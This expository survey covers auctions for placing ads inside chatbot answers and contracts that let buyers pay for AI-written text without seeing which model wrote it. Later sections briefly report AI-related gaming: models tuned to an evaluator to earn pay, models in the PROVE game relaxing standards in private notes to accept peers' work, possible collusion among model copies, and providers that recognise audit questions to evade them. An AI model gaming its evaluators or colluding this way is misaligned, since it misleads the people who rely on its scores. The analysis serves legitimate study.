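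The payment works as in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose the only available words are "fly" and "stay". The platform draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "stay" if the number is below the averaged probability of "stay" and "fly" if it isn't. With the airline's bid of 2, that probability is 0.567. If the number is 0.5, the platform writes "stay" and the airline pays nothing. If it is 0.65, the platform writes "fly", but it would have written "stay" if the airline had bid less than 1, so the airline pays 1. If it is 0.95, the platform would have written "fly" even without the airline's bid, so the airline pays nothing. On average, the airline pays 0.22 per word.

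### Why a higher bid has to help

This payment works only if the word switches in the advertiser's favour at exactly one bid. The averaging must therefore be *monotone*, meaning that a higher bid never gives the advertiser a worse result.

Dütting and colleagues compare sets of probabilities without assuming that the platform knows what each set is worth to an advertiser. They count one set as better than another only if, for every word, both probabilities are on the same side of the advertiser's own and the first is at least as close to it. If an advertiser wants a split of 60 to 40 between two words, 70 to 30 is better than 80 to 20. But neither 50 to 50 nor 80 to 20 counts as better than the other, because they are on opposite sides of 60 to 40.

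The weighted average is monotone by this definition. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities has a natural link to RLHF but isn't monotone. Suppose two advertisers both want "Hawaii" 50 percent of the time, but one wants "beach" 40 percent of the time and "flight" 10 percent, and the other wants the reverse. If they bid equally, the logarithmic average gives "Hawaii" 56 percent, more than either wants. As one advertiser raises its bid from zero to match the other's, the share of "Hawaii" climbs from 50 to 56 percent, moving further from the advertiser's target. If it keeps raising its bid, the share falls back towards 50 percent.

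Dütting and colleagues prove that an auction must essentially use monotone averaging if it meets two basic requirements. An advertiser must pay more if and only if it gets a better result, and which of two bids would get it the better result must not depend on what other advertisers bid.

### Honest bids from dishonest models

The token auction assumes that the platform knows every advertiser's model. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could gain by misreporting its word probabilities, because language models are so opaque.

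However, the airline can lower its payment by misreporting its model's probabilities. Suppose it presents a model that gives "fly" 0.85 instead of 0.6, and cuts its bid from 2 to 0.8. The auction still outputs "fly" with probability 0.433, but the airline's average payment falls from 0.22 to 0.11. The payment rule can't prevent this because it treats the reported probabilities as true and uses only the bid to calculate how much influence the airline bought.

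Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, also say that advertisers can easily manipulate the token auction if they can misreport their models. They note that an airline could pay for every word of a sentence recommending cheap flights, only for the random draw not to select the airline's name. Advertisers also pay more for longer answers.

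Dütting and colleagues demonstrated their auction with a customised version of Google's Bard. When a fictional airline and a fictional resort made similar bids, the model wrote joint ads for a holiday in Hawaii. When two competitors, Gamma Hotel and Beta Resort, made nearly equal bids, the weighted average sometimes produced ads for a "Gamma Resort" or a "Beta Hotel", neither of which was a bidder.

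### Choosing among whole answers

Soumalias and colleagues avoid half-finished sentences by auctioning whole answers. In their auction, MOSAIC, the platform generates a list of candidate answers, and each advertiser reports how much every candidate is worth to it. An advertiser can also submit its language model, from which the platform infers these values. The platform then picks a candidate at random, with a probability proportional to

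$$\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_g(y)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i r_i(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *r_i(y)* is the value that advertiser *i* reports for answer *y*, π₀ is the unpaid model, π_g is the model that wrote the candidates, and τ sets how strongly the platform favours the unpaid model. The unpaid model rarely names a brand, so the platform prompts π_g with short descriptions of the advertisers. The fraction corrects for this by reducing the weight of answers that the prompting made more likely.

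As the list grows, the choice approaches the best one under the usual RLHF objective, with advertisers' values in place of the reward model's score.

Suppose there are only two candidates, one that mentions the company offering lessons and one that names no company. Without advertising, the model would give each half the time. A mention is worth 2 cents to the company, no other advertiser takes part, and τ is 1 cent.

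| Value the company claims | Chance of a mention | True expected value | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 73% | 1.46 cents | 0.11 cents | 1.35 cents |
| 2 cents (true) | 88% | 1.76 cents | 0.33 cents | 1.43 cents |
| 4 cents | 98% | 1.96 cents | 0.60 cents | 1.36 cents |

The company pays even though nobody bids against it, because it also competes with the unpaid model. The platform sets the charge so that an honest advertiser's expected net benefit is

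$$\tau \log \sum_{y} \pi_{-i}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_i(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where π₋ᵢ(*y*) is the probability of choosing answer *y* if the advertiser had stayed out.

To charge ordinary VCG payments, the platform would have to find the best result among all possible answers, which nobody can compute. MOSAIC needs only the best result for the candidates on its list, which the formula for choosing an answer provides. Soumalias and colleagues prove that each advertiser does best in expectation by reporting honestly, even if every candidate is poor. An advertiser that puts no negative value on any candidate also does not lose money in expectation.

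The proof takes the list of answers as given, so it doesn't cover attempts to influence what goes on the list. Advertisers write the descriptions that go into the prompt, and a company could embellish its description to get more flattering answers onto the list. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should be accurate and easy to verify, but the payment doesn't ensure this.

The tests of MOSAIC used Llama 2 7B on 50 questions, with 25 random seeds and two invented advertisers per question. With 20 candidates, the results came close to the estimated ideal. Four candidates generated using the advertisers' descriptions did better than 20 generated without them. The advertisers' values came from copies of the same model with advertising instructions added, so no company chose what to report.

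### A model that reads the bids

Writing many candidate answers to every question takes extra computing. *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one model to take bids into account as it writes. Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The model receives the question, a user profile, and the available ads with their bids, then writes a single answer.

Training alternates between two steps. The first trains a click predictor on users' responses to the model's answers. In the second, the model writes several answers to each question, and the platform scores each answer by summing each ad's bid times its predicted click rate, with a penalty for too many ads or bad formatting. Direct preference optimization then makes the model more likely to write high-scoring answers.

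Myerson showed in 1981 how to make honest bids best in this kind of auction, provided a higher bid never brings fewer clicks. If *A(b)* is the expected number of clicks at a bid of *b*, the advertiser pays

$$b\,A(b) - \int_0^{b} A(z)\,dz$$

In effect, an advertiser buys each additional click at the lowest bid that would have secured it. Suppose an ad has a 1 percent chance of a click at any bid below 20 cents and a 3 percent chance at higher bids. An advertiser that bids 50 cents pays nothing for the 1 percent chance it would have had anyway and 20 cents for each extra click, or 0.4 cents per answer on average.

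Zhao and colleagues find that calculating this exactly takes too much computation, because the platform would have to work out how every lower bid would have changed the answers. They charge the full bid for each click instead. An advertiser that values a click at $1 and bids $1 then gains nothing, so it will bid less. Zhao and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and that advertisers in it bid further below their value for a click when bidding higher brings few extra clicks.

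Honest bidding does work for companies that want the most click value while meeting a target return. If a click is worth $1 and the company demands $2 of value for every dollar it spends, its honest bid is 50 cents. A higher bid misses the target, and a lower one can't win more clicks. But the proofs apply to a model that maximises the platform's objective perfectly, which the trained model only approximates. In tests after three rounds of training, higher bids consistently brought more clicks.

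Zhao and colleagues tested their model on 3,000 questions with 100 real ads from an online shopping platform, using a language model to play the users. Their model earned 171 units per question, compared with 107 for MOSAIC, and inserted 2.4 ads instead of 3.3. The comparison fixed the bids in advance and, for every method, counted the full bid as revenue for each click. Real advertisers would bid less if they had to pay their full bid, so the test shows that the model places ads well but not how much money it would make.

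### Ads that must beat the unpaid text

Some ads don't belong in an answer at any plausible price. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, make every ad compete with unpaid content, such as a Wikipedia page. Advertisers bid per click for a place in the next passage, which can be a single sentence. The platform scores how relevant each ad and the unpaid content are to the question, then accepts an ad only if its bid is at least

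$$r_i = \frac{f(q_0)}{q_i}$$

where *q_i* is the relevance of the ad, *q₀* is the relevance of the unpaid content, and *f* sets how much the platform values that content. In their example, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The unpaid content has a relevance of 0.80 and *f*(*q*₀) is 2 × 0.80^0.8, or 1.67, which gives the following minimum bids.

| Advertiser | Relevance | Minimum bid | Actual bid | Accepted? |
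|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (lodging) | 0.67 | 2.50 | 3 | Yes |
| SunWing (flights) | 0.62 | 2.70 | 3 | Yes |
| WanderBite (dining) | 0.61 | 2.74 | 2 | No |
| GridPower | 0.59 | 2.84 | 1 | No |
| NovaSkin (skin care) | 0.49 | 3.41 | 2 | No |

The platform then picks one accepted ad or the unpaid content at random, favouring relevant ads with high bids, and the model writes the passage around it. The platform sets payments by Myerson's rule. In a second version, it picks the best combination of ads for a longer passage and charges VCG payments. Han and Dai prove for both versions that honest bidding is an advertiser's best strategy whatever the others do, and that an honest advertiser never expects to lose by taking part.

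These guarantees cover one passage at a time. In one variant, a winner can't appear again in the same answer, so an advertiser might bid low at first in the hope of getting a cheaper place later.

Han and Dai simulated four scenarios 100 times each and compared their auctions with earlier ones by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, which always inserted three ads. In the Hawaii scenario, Han and Dai's auctions inserted about two ads, earned more from each and produced answers closer in meaning to one without ads. Total revenue per answer, calculated by multiplying the average revenue per ad by the average number of ads, was slightly higher than in the earlier auction when ads could repeat (about 3.5 compared with 3.4). It was lower when ads couldn't repeat (2.7 compared with 3.2) and in the version with combinations (2.1 compared with 2.6). A platform might therefore have to give up income to keep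 its answers close to the ad-free ones.

### Charging for predicted clicks

A platform that charges by the click has to predict how likely people are to click ads in text it has just generated. In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses*, Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe three obstacles. There are no public records of clicks on such ads, people disagree too much about whether they would click, and leading language models tend to give high scores to fluent writing.

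Turner-Smith and colleagues therefore create artificial labels. A language model scores each ad from 1 to 5 on six features, including relevance, quality of writing and urgency. A formula multiplies the writing score by the relevance score and divides by 5. An ad that scores 4 for writing gets 4 if its relevance is 5 but 1.6 if its relevance is 2. The formula then adjusts this result by up to half for each of 30 simulated personalities and averages the 30 adjusted values. They then train a smaller model to predict these labels.

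The smaller model passed 79 percent of tests of whether its scores responded to relevance, compared with 60 to 67 percent for three leading models. Its scores also matched 86 percent of the choices that five people made between pairs of ads. These results are encouraging, but nobody has compared the scores with real clicks, and people don't necessarily click the ads they prefer.

An advertiser's bid influences which answer the platform generates or selects. Turner-Smith and colleagues derive the only payment rule that makes honest bidding an advertiser's best strategy. They use predicted click intent to measure what the advertiser gets, and demonstrate the rule on an auction that picks the best of several answers.

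The guarantee depends on accurate predictions. In the earlier example, suppose the platform predicts that bidding above 20 cents raises the chance of a click from 1 to 3 percent, but the chance rises to only 1.5 percent. If the platform charges for predicted clicks, an advertiser that values a click at 50 cents pays 0.4 cents for extra clicks worth 0.25 cents, so it would do better to bid below 20 cents.

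### Several ads in one answer

When an answer contains several ads, each can take clicks from those after it. *A Truthful-in-Expectation 2-Approximation for Pair-Specific Cascade Auctions in AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Gao and Cai, 2026) assumes that a user reads the ads in order and leaves after the first click. Each advertiser bids its value per click, and the platform knows how likely a user is to click each ad in each position when the ad appears alone.

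Suppose three ads have click rates of 50, 40 and 60 percent when each is shown alone. Shown together in that order, they get clicks 50, 20 and 18 percent of the time, because many users leave before reaching the later ads. Nobody knows a fast way to find the arrangement with the highest total value. Approximate methods can give an advertiser fewer clicks for a higher bid, and then no payment rule can make honest bidding every advertiser's best strategy.

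Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by sometimes dropping ads at random. The platform keeps the first ad 53 percent of the time, the second 71 percent of the time and the last every time. The three ads then get clicks 26, 21 and 32 percent of the time, which is 53 percent of what each would get alone. Because every ad loses the same proportion, the platform can quickly calculate the value of any arrangement of this kind and find the best one. A higher bid then never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks, and standard payments make honest bidding best on average.

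The drawback is fewer clicks. In the example, the chance that the user clicks any ad falls from 88 to 79 percent. Jiang and colleagues prove that the total value to advertisers is always at least half the maximum possible. The best previous guarantee for a method known to be monotone weakened as the number of positions grew. Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations to measure value, running time and the effect of errors in the click rates.

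The method requires the platform to control the order in which users see the ads. Jiang and colleagues report that another group independently reached the same guarantee with a method that also works when the order is fixed. The auction decides only which advertiser goes where, and the platform still has to generate the text around the ads.

### What protects the reader?

In most of these auctions, "truthful" describes advertisers' bids, not the text users read. The designs differ in whether they give the unpaid answer any weight. The token auction gives it none, because it sells space the platform has already set aside for advertising. Jiang and colleagues' auction limits the number of ads and lets the platform exclude some placements, but it maximises only the advertisers' value. MOSAIC and *LLM-Auction* penalise departures from the unpaid model, and Han and Dai make ads compete with unpaid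 content.

A penalty raises the price of moving away from the unpaid model's answers but doesn't forbid it. Suppose τ is 1 cent in MOSAIC and the unpaid model would mention a product in only one answer in 1,000. With a long enough list of candidate answers, an advertiser that values the mention at 7 cents would get it about half the time, for an average charge of less than 3 cents per question. To keep out a dubious medicine, the platform would need a much larger τ or an outright ban.

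Similarity to the answer without ads doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since an answer can include a false sentence and otherwise stay the same. Han and Dai measure quality by this similarity and leave factual accuracy for future work. In the token auction's demonstrations, the prompts gave only a brand and a kind of holiday, but the model invented a 20 percent discount on flights and a $1,000 price for a week at the resort. MOSAIC's sample answer attributes apps and games to the instrument shop, although the shop's description mentions only instruments and learning aids.

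None of the auctions includes an independent check of the ads' claims. Zhao and colleagues do not let their model change ad titles, and they suggest that its training score could later include accuracy and trust. A platform could check claims before they enter the auction, but it would also have to check the finished text, because the model can add claims that no advertiser made.

Another problem is that readers may not know which recommendations are paid for. MOSAIC's sample answer recommends both advertisers without disclosing that they paid. *LLM-Auction* marks each ad with its title and an identifying number, mainly so that the simulated user can recognise it. Labels may not be enough for real readers. Turner-Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues in which a substantial share of readers didn't recognise a sponsored recommendation even when it was disclosed. A click-based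 auction could make this worse, since an ad that readers mistake for advice may get more clicks.

### How companies sell ads in chatbots

Advertising in chatbots seems to have started with ads separate from the model's answer, rather than auctions over its wording. Zhao and colleagues write in *LLM-Auction* that companies place ads outside the generated text, such as in fixed slots attached to an answer, citing announcements by Google from 2023 and by Microsoft and Perplexity from 2024. A platform can sell these slots through an ordinary search auction, and the model can write its answer without seeing the bids.

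Those announcements are too old to show how companies sell ads in late 2026. Turner-Smith and colleagues describe advertising as increasingly part of the answer itself, but neither they nor the other papers identify a company that auctions the text. Some of the researchers come from companies with large advertising businesses. Most of the token auction's designers were at Google, and the whole *LLM-Auction* team works for Alibaba's shopping platforms. But their published tests used fictional brands or simulated users, so the tests don't show whether real advertisers would bid honestly or whether readers would accept the results.

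## How can a buyer pay for text without seeing which model wrote it?

Companies that buy text from an AI provider usually pay a fixed price per token (a word or part of a word). The provider runs the model on its own computers, so the buyer sees the text but not which model wrote it. A provider can therefore charge for an expensive model, use a cheaper one and keep the difference. One bad answer doesn't prove that the provider did this, because even the best models sometimes write badly. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, treat this as moral hazard, with the provider's choice of model taking the place of an annotator's effort.

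A developer has the same problem when it buys AI-written labels or sample answers for training. It may pay for a leading model's judgments and get a small model's.

### Paying only for text that passes

Suppose a hospital buys summaries of medical notes. The provider's cheap model costs $1 per summary, and 60 percent of those summaries pass the hospital's quality check. Its better model costs $3, and 90 percent pass. At a flat price of $4 per summary, the provider earns $3 with the cheap model and $1 with the better one, so it uses the cheap one.

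If the hospital instead pays *t* dollars for each summary that passes and nothing for the rest, the provider does at least as well with the better model when

$$0.9t - 3 \ge 0.6t - 1$$

The payment must therefore be at least $6.67. The hospital expects to pay $6.00 per summary, and the provider keeps $3.00 after its costs.

The provider keeps this much because of *limited liability*, the rule that payments can't be negative. If the hospital could pay $3.67 for a pass and collect a $3 fine for a failure, it would pay $3.00 on average and the provider would just cover its costs.

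The extra expense can also change which model the hospital prefers. If the hospital could see which model wrote a summary and pay that model's cost, it would prefer the better model whenever a passing summary was worth more than $6.67 to it. Under the contract, it prefers the better model only if a passing summary is worth more than $16.67. Below that, it does better to pay $1 and accept the cheap model's work.

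A more informative check lets the hospital pay less. If only 45 percent of the cheap model's summaries passed, the hospital could pay $4.44 for a pass, or $4.00 on average. At 30 percent, the average would fall to $3.00. Below that, the provider would lose money and refuse the work.

The hospital may also be able to learn more from its existing check. Suppose the check gives three grades, and a summary passes if it is good or excellent.

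| Grade | Cheap model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40% | 10% |
| Good | 50% | 60% |
| Excellent | 10% | 30% |

A "good" rating is weak evidence of which model wrote a summary, since both models get it often. The better model gets "excellent" three times as often as the cheap one. If the hospital pays only for excellent summaries, it must offer $10 for each, but its average payment per summary falls from $6.00 to $3.00.

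### Contracts as hypothesis tests

Saig and colleagues generalise this to any number of models and scores. An automated evaluator scores each answer, and the contract sets a payment of zero or more for each possible score. The provider uses whichever model earns it the most on average. Both sides know from past data how often each model gets each score. The buyer wants the provider to use the most expensive model, and may aim to minimise the average payment, the maximum payment (the *budget*) or the variance of the payment.

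For the first two goals, Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test uses the score to decide whether to accept the text as the better model's work. A false positive (FP) accepts the cheap model's text, a false negative (FN) rejects the better model's, and a true positive (TP) accepts the better model's. If the provider saves *b* by cheating, then

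$$\text{budget} = \frac{b}{1-(FP+FN)} \qquad\qquad \text{average payment} = \frac{b}{1-FP/TP}$$

Using the better model raises the provider's chance of being paid by TP − FP, so a payment of *b*/(TP − FP) exactly makes up for the saving *b* it gives up. Since TP − FP equals 1 − (FP + FN), the budget is *b*/(1 − (FP + FN)). A provider using the better model is paid with probability TP, so the average payment is TP × *b*/(TP − FP).

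| The hospital pays for | FP | FN | Budget | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and excellent | 60% | 10% | $6.67 | $6.00 |
| Excellent only | 10% | 70% | $10.00 | $3.00 |

A buyer that wants a small budget should therefore minimise the sum of the two error rates, and a buyer that wants a low average payment should minimise the ratio of false to true positives. Minimising the ratio can be hard on the provider, which here would earn nothing on 70 percent of its honest work.

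### When the buyer doesn't know the provider's costs

The hospital needs to know how much the provider could save, but providers rarely publish their costs. Saig and colleagues therefore propose *cost-robust* contracts, which work for any costs within a known range.

Suppose the provider also has a middle model that costs $2 and passes 75 percent of the time. If the hospital knows this, paying $6.67 for a pass is still enough, because switching to the middle model saves the provider $1 and loses it 15 percent of $6.67, which is also $1. But if the hospital knows only that no switch saves more than $2, it must allow for a middle model that costs $1, and so has to pay $13.33 for a pass.

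The hardest case for the buyer is always the one in which every cheaper model saves the maximum amount. The models then differ only in how often they get each score, so the buyer needs a test that can tell the target model from all the others, even the most similar one. Statisticians call this a *composite* test because it compares one hypothesis with a group of alternatives. Using the test's worst error rates across those alternatives in the two formulas above gives the best cost-robust contracts.

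If switching always saves between *a* and *b*, the smallest cost-robust budget is at most *b*/*a* times the smallest budget with known costs. In the example, *b*/*a* is 2, and the payment reaches this limit by doubling.

### What the contracts cost on real models

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for two of Meta's model families, Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which each come in small (7B), medium (13B) and large (70B) versions. They estimated costs from electricity use alone, at roughly 18, 24 and 64 cents per million tokens.

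For two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, the evaluator ran tests on the code. On both sets, the payment was about 15 percent higher when the buyer didn't know the costs. MBPP is the easier set, but its contract cost more because the large model's lead over the others was smaller.

The conversation experiments used MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions, with answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. The table covers contracts that never pay less for a higher score, with amounts in dollars per million tokens.

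| The buyer minimises | Costs known | Only the range of costs known | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | $4.19 | $4.82 | 15% |
| Budget | $6.16 | $6.63 | 7.6% |
| Standard deviation of payment | $1.71 | $1.83 | 7% |

The paper gives the increase in the budget as 1.7 percent, but the two budgets in its own table differ by 7.6 percent.

Not knowing the costs therefore adds little to what the buyer pays. The evaluator adds more, since even the lowest average payment, $4.19, is more than six times the large model's electricity cost. The payments in the cost-robust version imply that GPT-4 gave scores that earn money to about 39 percent of the large model's answers and 36 percent of a smaller model's.

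Allowing higher scores to earn less than lower ones cuts the average payment from $4.82 to 92 cents, but this saving looks like an accident of the data. The contract pays for only one score, which earns $73.40. The large model received that score about 1.25 percent of the time and a smaller model half as often, a difference of one answer in 160. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks don't reflect the range of real requests, and a buyer that estimates score rates from so few answers could easily set the wrong payment.

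### Do providers really switch models?

The clearest evidence concerns unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the official service isn't available. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services. They tested 24 model offerings from three of the services with a fingerprinting method, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions, and 11 failed. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84 percent right through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. A fingerprint doesn't prove which model is running, and these results don't show that the companies that own the models cheat their customers.

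How much a buyer must pay depends heavily on the choice of test. In one suspected switch, a reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6 percent and Qwen 42.9. On AIME, a mathematics competition, they scored 14.4 and 3.3 percent. By the formula for the average payment, a buyer using GPQA questions would have to pay about 27 times what the provider saves by switching. With AIME questions, the buyer would have to pay only 1.3 times the saving, or the provider's full cost if that is higher.

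A buyer could also base payment on an audit of the model's identity. When Zhang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting method on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of switches. With those error rates, the hospital could pay $3.09 whenever the audit found the right model. Its average payment would be $3.00, half what it pays with the quality check.

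Audits are much less reliable when the switch is subtle. Providers can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals by their text, but they did no better than chance. The quantized and original models also had similar benchmark scores. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced a statistical comparison of two sets of answers that could detect quantization in a large model, but not when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized version. A later audit, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), detected reduced precision, though its success depended on the model and the questions.

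Providers can also defeat audits by recognising the audit questions and using the right model only for those. Cai and colleagues see the most promise in trusted hardware, chips that can certify which model is running, but the provider has to agree to use it. In their test with many simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced the text produced per second by less than 3 percent.

A quality contract can't make the provider use the better of two models if no test on the hospital's own work can tell them apart. The hospital may lose little beyond the overcharge, unless the cheaper model makes rare mistakes that the tests miss. But if a researcher publishes results under one model's name and another model produced them, the results are wrong, however good the answers were.

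### Using a second check sparingly

More checking lowers the payments a contract requires, but checking also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts in which the buyer starts with a cheap check and decides from the result whether to pay for a better one. Suppose the hospital's first check is free and a second, independent check costs 50 cents and has the same pass rates. The hospital runs the second check only on summaries that pass the first, and pays $4.44 if they pass both. On average, it spends $3.60 on payments and 45 cents on checking, for a total of $4.05, compared with $6.00 when it uses only the first check.

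Inspection can also cost as much as the buyer would gain from the better model. In one example, the better model costs $1 and its work is worth $2, but only a $1 inspection can reveal which model the provider used. The model and the inspection together cost $2, so the buyer gains nothing.

A buyer who inspects at random could, in theory, inspect extremely rarely and promise an enormous reward for passing, which would cut the cost of inspection almost to zero. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues consider this unrealistic. One of their remedies is to cap the payment after an inspection at what the provider would have received without one, so that an inspection can never raise its pay.

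Providers can also save money without switching models, by giving the right model fewer tokens to reason with. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a provider that secretly chooses both the model and its token budget, and receives a fixed share of the result's value. They find a threshold share at which the provider changes models. In the hospital example, if a passing summary is worth $20, the threshold is one third, or $6.67, as before. In their simulations, buyers and providers that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contract.

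### Buyers who can leave at any time

So far the hospital has bought a fixed number of summaries. But customers can usually cancel a subscription or stop using a service whenever they like, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can ruin a good contract.

Suppose the hospital keeps requesting summaries until it gets an acceptable one, then pays $6.67 once, whichever model the provider uses. On average, the better model needs 1.11 attempts, which cost the provider $3.33 in total, and the cheap model needs 1.67 attempts, which cost $1.67. The provider therefore earns more with the cheap model, even though the same payment worked when the hospital requested only one summary.

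A contract that pays only if every summary passes is the cheapest on average for a fixed batch. But a hospital that leaves after the first failure never pays anything, so the provider has no reason to use the better model.

Velasevic and colleagues solve this by paying a fixed sum at the end if the whole record is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheap one. In the example, a failure is four times as likely with the cheap model, while a pass is 1.5 times as likely with the promised one. The buyer therefore pays for a record with one failure only if it also has at least four passes.

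The sum must be large enough for every rule the hospital might use to decide when to leave. If the hospital may continue until the first failure, which takes ten summaries on average with the better model, the sum must be at least $52. But the hospital would owe the same amount if it left after one passing summary. The contract keeps the maximum payment as low as possible, but it doesn't guarantee each buyer a fair price.

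This approach also requires the provider to accept the buyer's terms. Velasevic and colleagues assume that buyers, alone or together, have enough bargaining power to set the contract. A large hospital chain might have that power, but most customers of AI companies pay the listed price.

### Counting tokens

Paying by the token also lets a provider overcharge without changing the model or the text, because the same word can be divided into tokens in different ways. For example, a model might write "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider might report four, but the customer would see the same word (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025, *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*).

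They prove that if a price is the sum of separate charges for each token, and the provider never gains by misreporting tokens, then the price must depend only on the characters in the text. The provider could always report a word as single characters, so the charge for any token must equal the total charge for its characters. One such scheme charges the same price for every character. The provider's costs still depend on tokens, so its profit will vary from answer to answer, but it can set the price per character to keep the same average profit.

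A price per character doesn't stop a provider from using a cheaper model, and the provider still earns more from a long-winded answer than from a short one. Customers also can't count the characters in text they never see. Many models reason at length before they answer, and *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reports that most major providers charge for this reasoning but show customers at most a summary. In one of the paper's examples, the model used 2,624 reasoning tokens for an answer of a few hundred tokens.

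Several audits try to verify such counts. *CoIn* (2025) describes one in which a trusted third party checks the hidden tokens, with a detection rate of up to 94.7 percent. But according to *Token Inflation* (2026), a dishonest provider can defeat this audit and two others, because the evidence they check doesn't establish that the count is accurate. Paying for quality avoids the problem, since a provider paid only for passing summaries gains nothing by inflating the count.

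### When the provider writes for the evaluator

These contracts can work even if the evaluator makes mistakes, as long as the buyer knows how often each model passes. But those rates can change once payment depends on them. Suppose the provider spends 10 cents more per summary to adapt its cheap model to the hospital's check, and the pass rate rises from 60 to 80 percent although the summaries are no more accurate. At $6.67 per pass, the provider now earns $4.23 per summary with the adapted model and $3.00 with the better one. The hospital would have to pay $19 per pass to make the better model as profitable. If the adapted model passed as often as the better one, no payment per pass would be high enough.

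Cost-robust contracts allow for unknown costs, but they don't solve this problem because the buyer still has to know how every model the provider might use would score, including any it hasn't built yet.

None of the experiments tests this danger. The MT-Bench answers came from models that nobody had adapted to the contract, and Velasevic and colleagues also used existing benchmark results. The risk probably depends on the task. Code that passes a large set of hidden tests is likely to be useful, but each MBPP problem has only three tests, which a program can pass without handling other cases. An AI judge's score may be easier to inflate with a confident tone or extra detail.

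If a developer grades the labels it buys by how well they agree with its own reward model, the supplier does best to imitate that model, and the developer pays for judgments it already had. The developer could instead have experts check a random sample, or score several models' answers against one another, which the next section discusses.

Keeping the evaluator secret would make it harder to exploit, but the provider has to know enough to see that the better model will earn more. The hospital could publish its general standards and each model's past pass rate while hiding the exact checks, as with gold questions. It would also need to change the checks regularly, because a provider that learns which summaries earned money can gradually work out what the evaluator rewards.

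## Do these payments work when the annotator is a language model?

A language model can do an annotator's job, but it has no use for money. The developer can still apply a payment formula to the model's answers and use the resulting score to rank models or answers, or as a training reward.

Some of the earlier difficulties disappear when the payment is a score. The developer spends no money on a score, so it can be as large as the developer likes. It can also be negative, since a model can't turn down a penalty or opt out of the work.

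Other assumptions need testing. A proof that honesty earns the highest score doesn't show that a model will be honest. If the developer uses scores only to rank models, a model may not respond to them at all. If the developer trains on the scores, training reinforces whichever of the model's attempted answers scored well, and those may reflect a mediocre strategy or exploit a flaw in the scoring. In an equilibrium, no annotator can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several may gain by changing together. This could happen if copies of one model fill every role and the developer trains them together.

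Models can respond to a badly designed score even without training. In a game described in *PROVE* (2026), models judge one another's work and see feedback on their verdicts. If a peer is right 70 percent of the time, always accepting its work earns 7 points on average and always rejecting it earns 3, so a model gains by accepting without evidence. The models increasingly did so, apparently through their private notes. When a model that had been rejecting work wrote a note relaxing its standards, its next verdict was an acceptance 63.8 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent after other notes.

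### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, scores a model's answer by how well it helps to predict another model's answer. Two participants, the source and the target, answer the same question separately. A third model, the expert, calculates the probability of the target's exact answer, once after reading the source's answer and once without it. The source earns

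$$S_s = \sum_t \sum_j \left[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\right]$$

where *A_s* is the source's answer, *A_t* is the target's, and *P_j* is the probability given by expert *j*. If reading the source's answer raises that probability from 10 to 40 percent, the source earns log 4, or 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 5 percent, the source loses 0.69. The expert also sees three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which show how the target tends to respond.

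The method relies on better-informed participants to predict the mistakes of others. Slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* illustrate this with a puzzle about how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, but the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that many others will say three, while someone who says three is unlikely to predict that others will say four.

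In one of the paper's examples, three participants explain when a legal rule about original documents doesn't apply. Eve's answer involves a mind-reading specialist. Reading it lowers the log probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, which takes 16.4 off Eve's score. Ruth scores 34.9 in total, Grace 33.8 and Eve −16.7. Grace's "all of the above" appears to be correct, so the method gave Eve's absurd answer the lowest score but ranked Ruth's partly correct answer slightly above Grace's.

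### What the proof requires

Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove that honesty by participants and experts is an equilibrium if they share prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average payoff. A source's average score is then the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and distorting an answer can't increase it.

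The proof assumes that the expert draws the right conclusions from what it reads, that participants don't collude, and that each participant's report depends only on its own private answer. As with some of the payment rules for people, always reversing the answers could pay as much as reporting them honestly.

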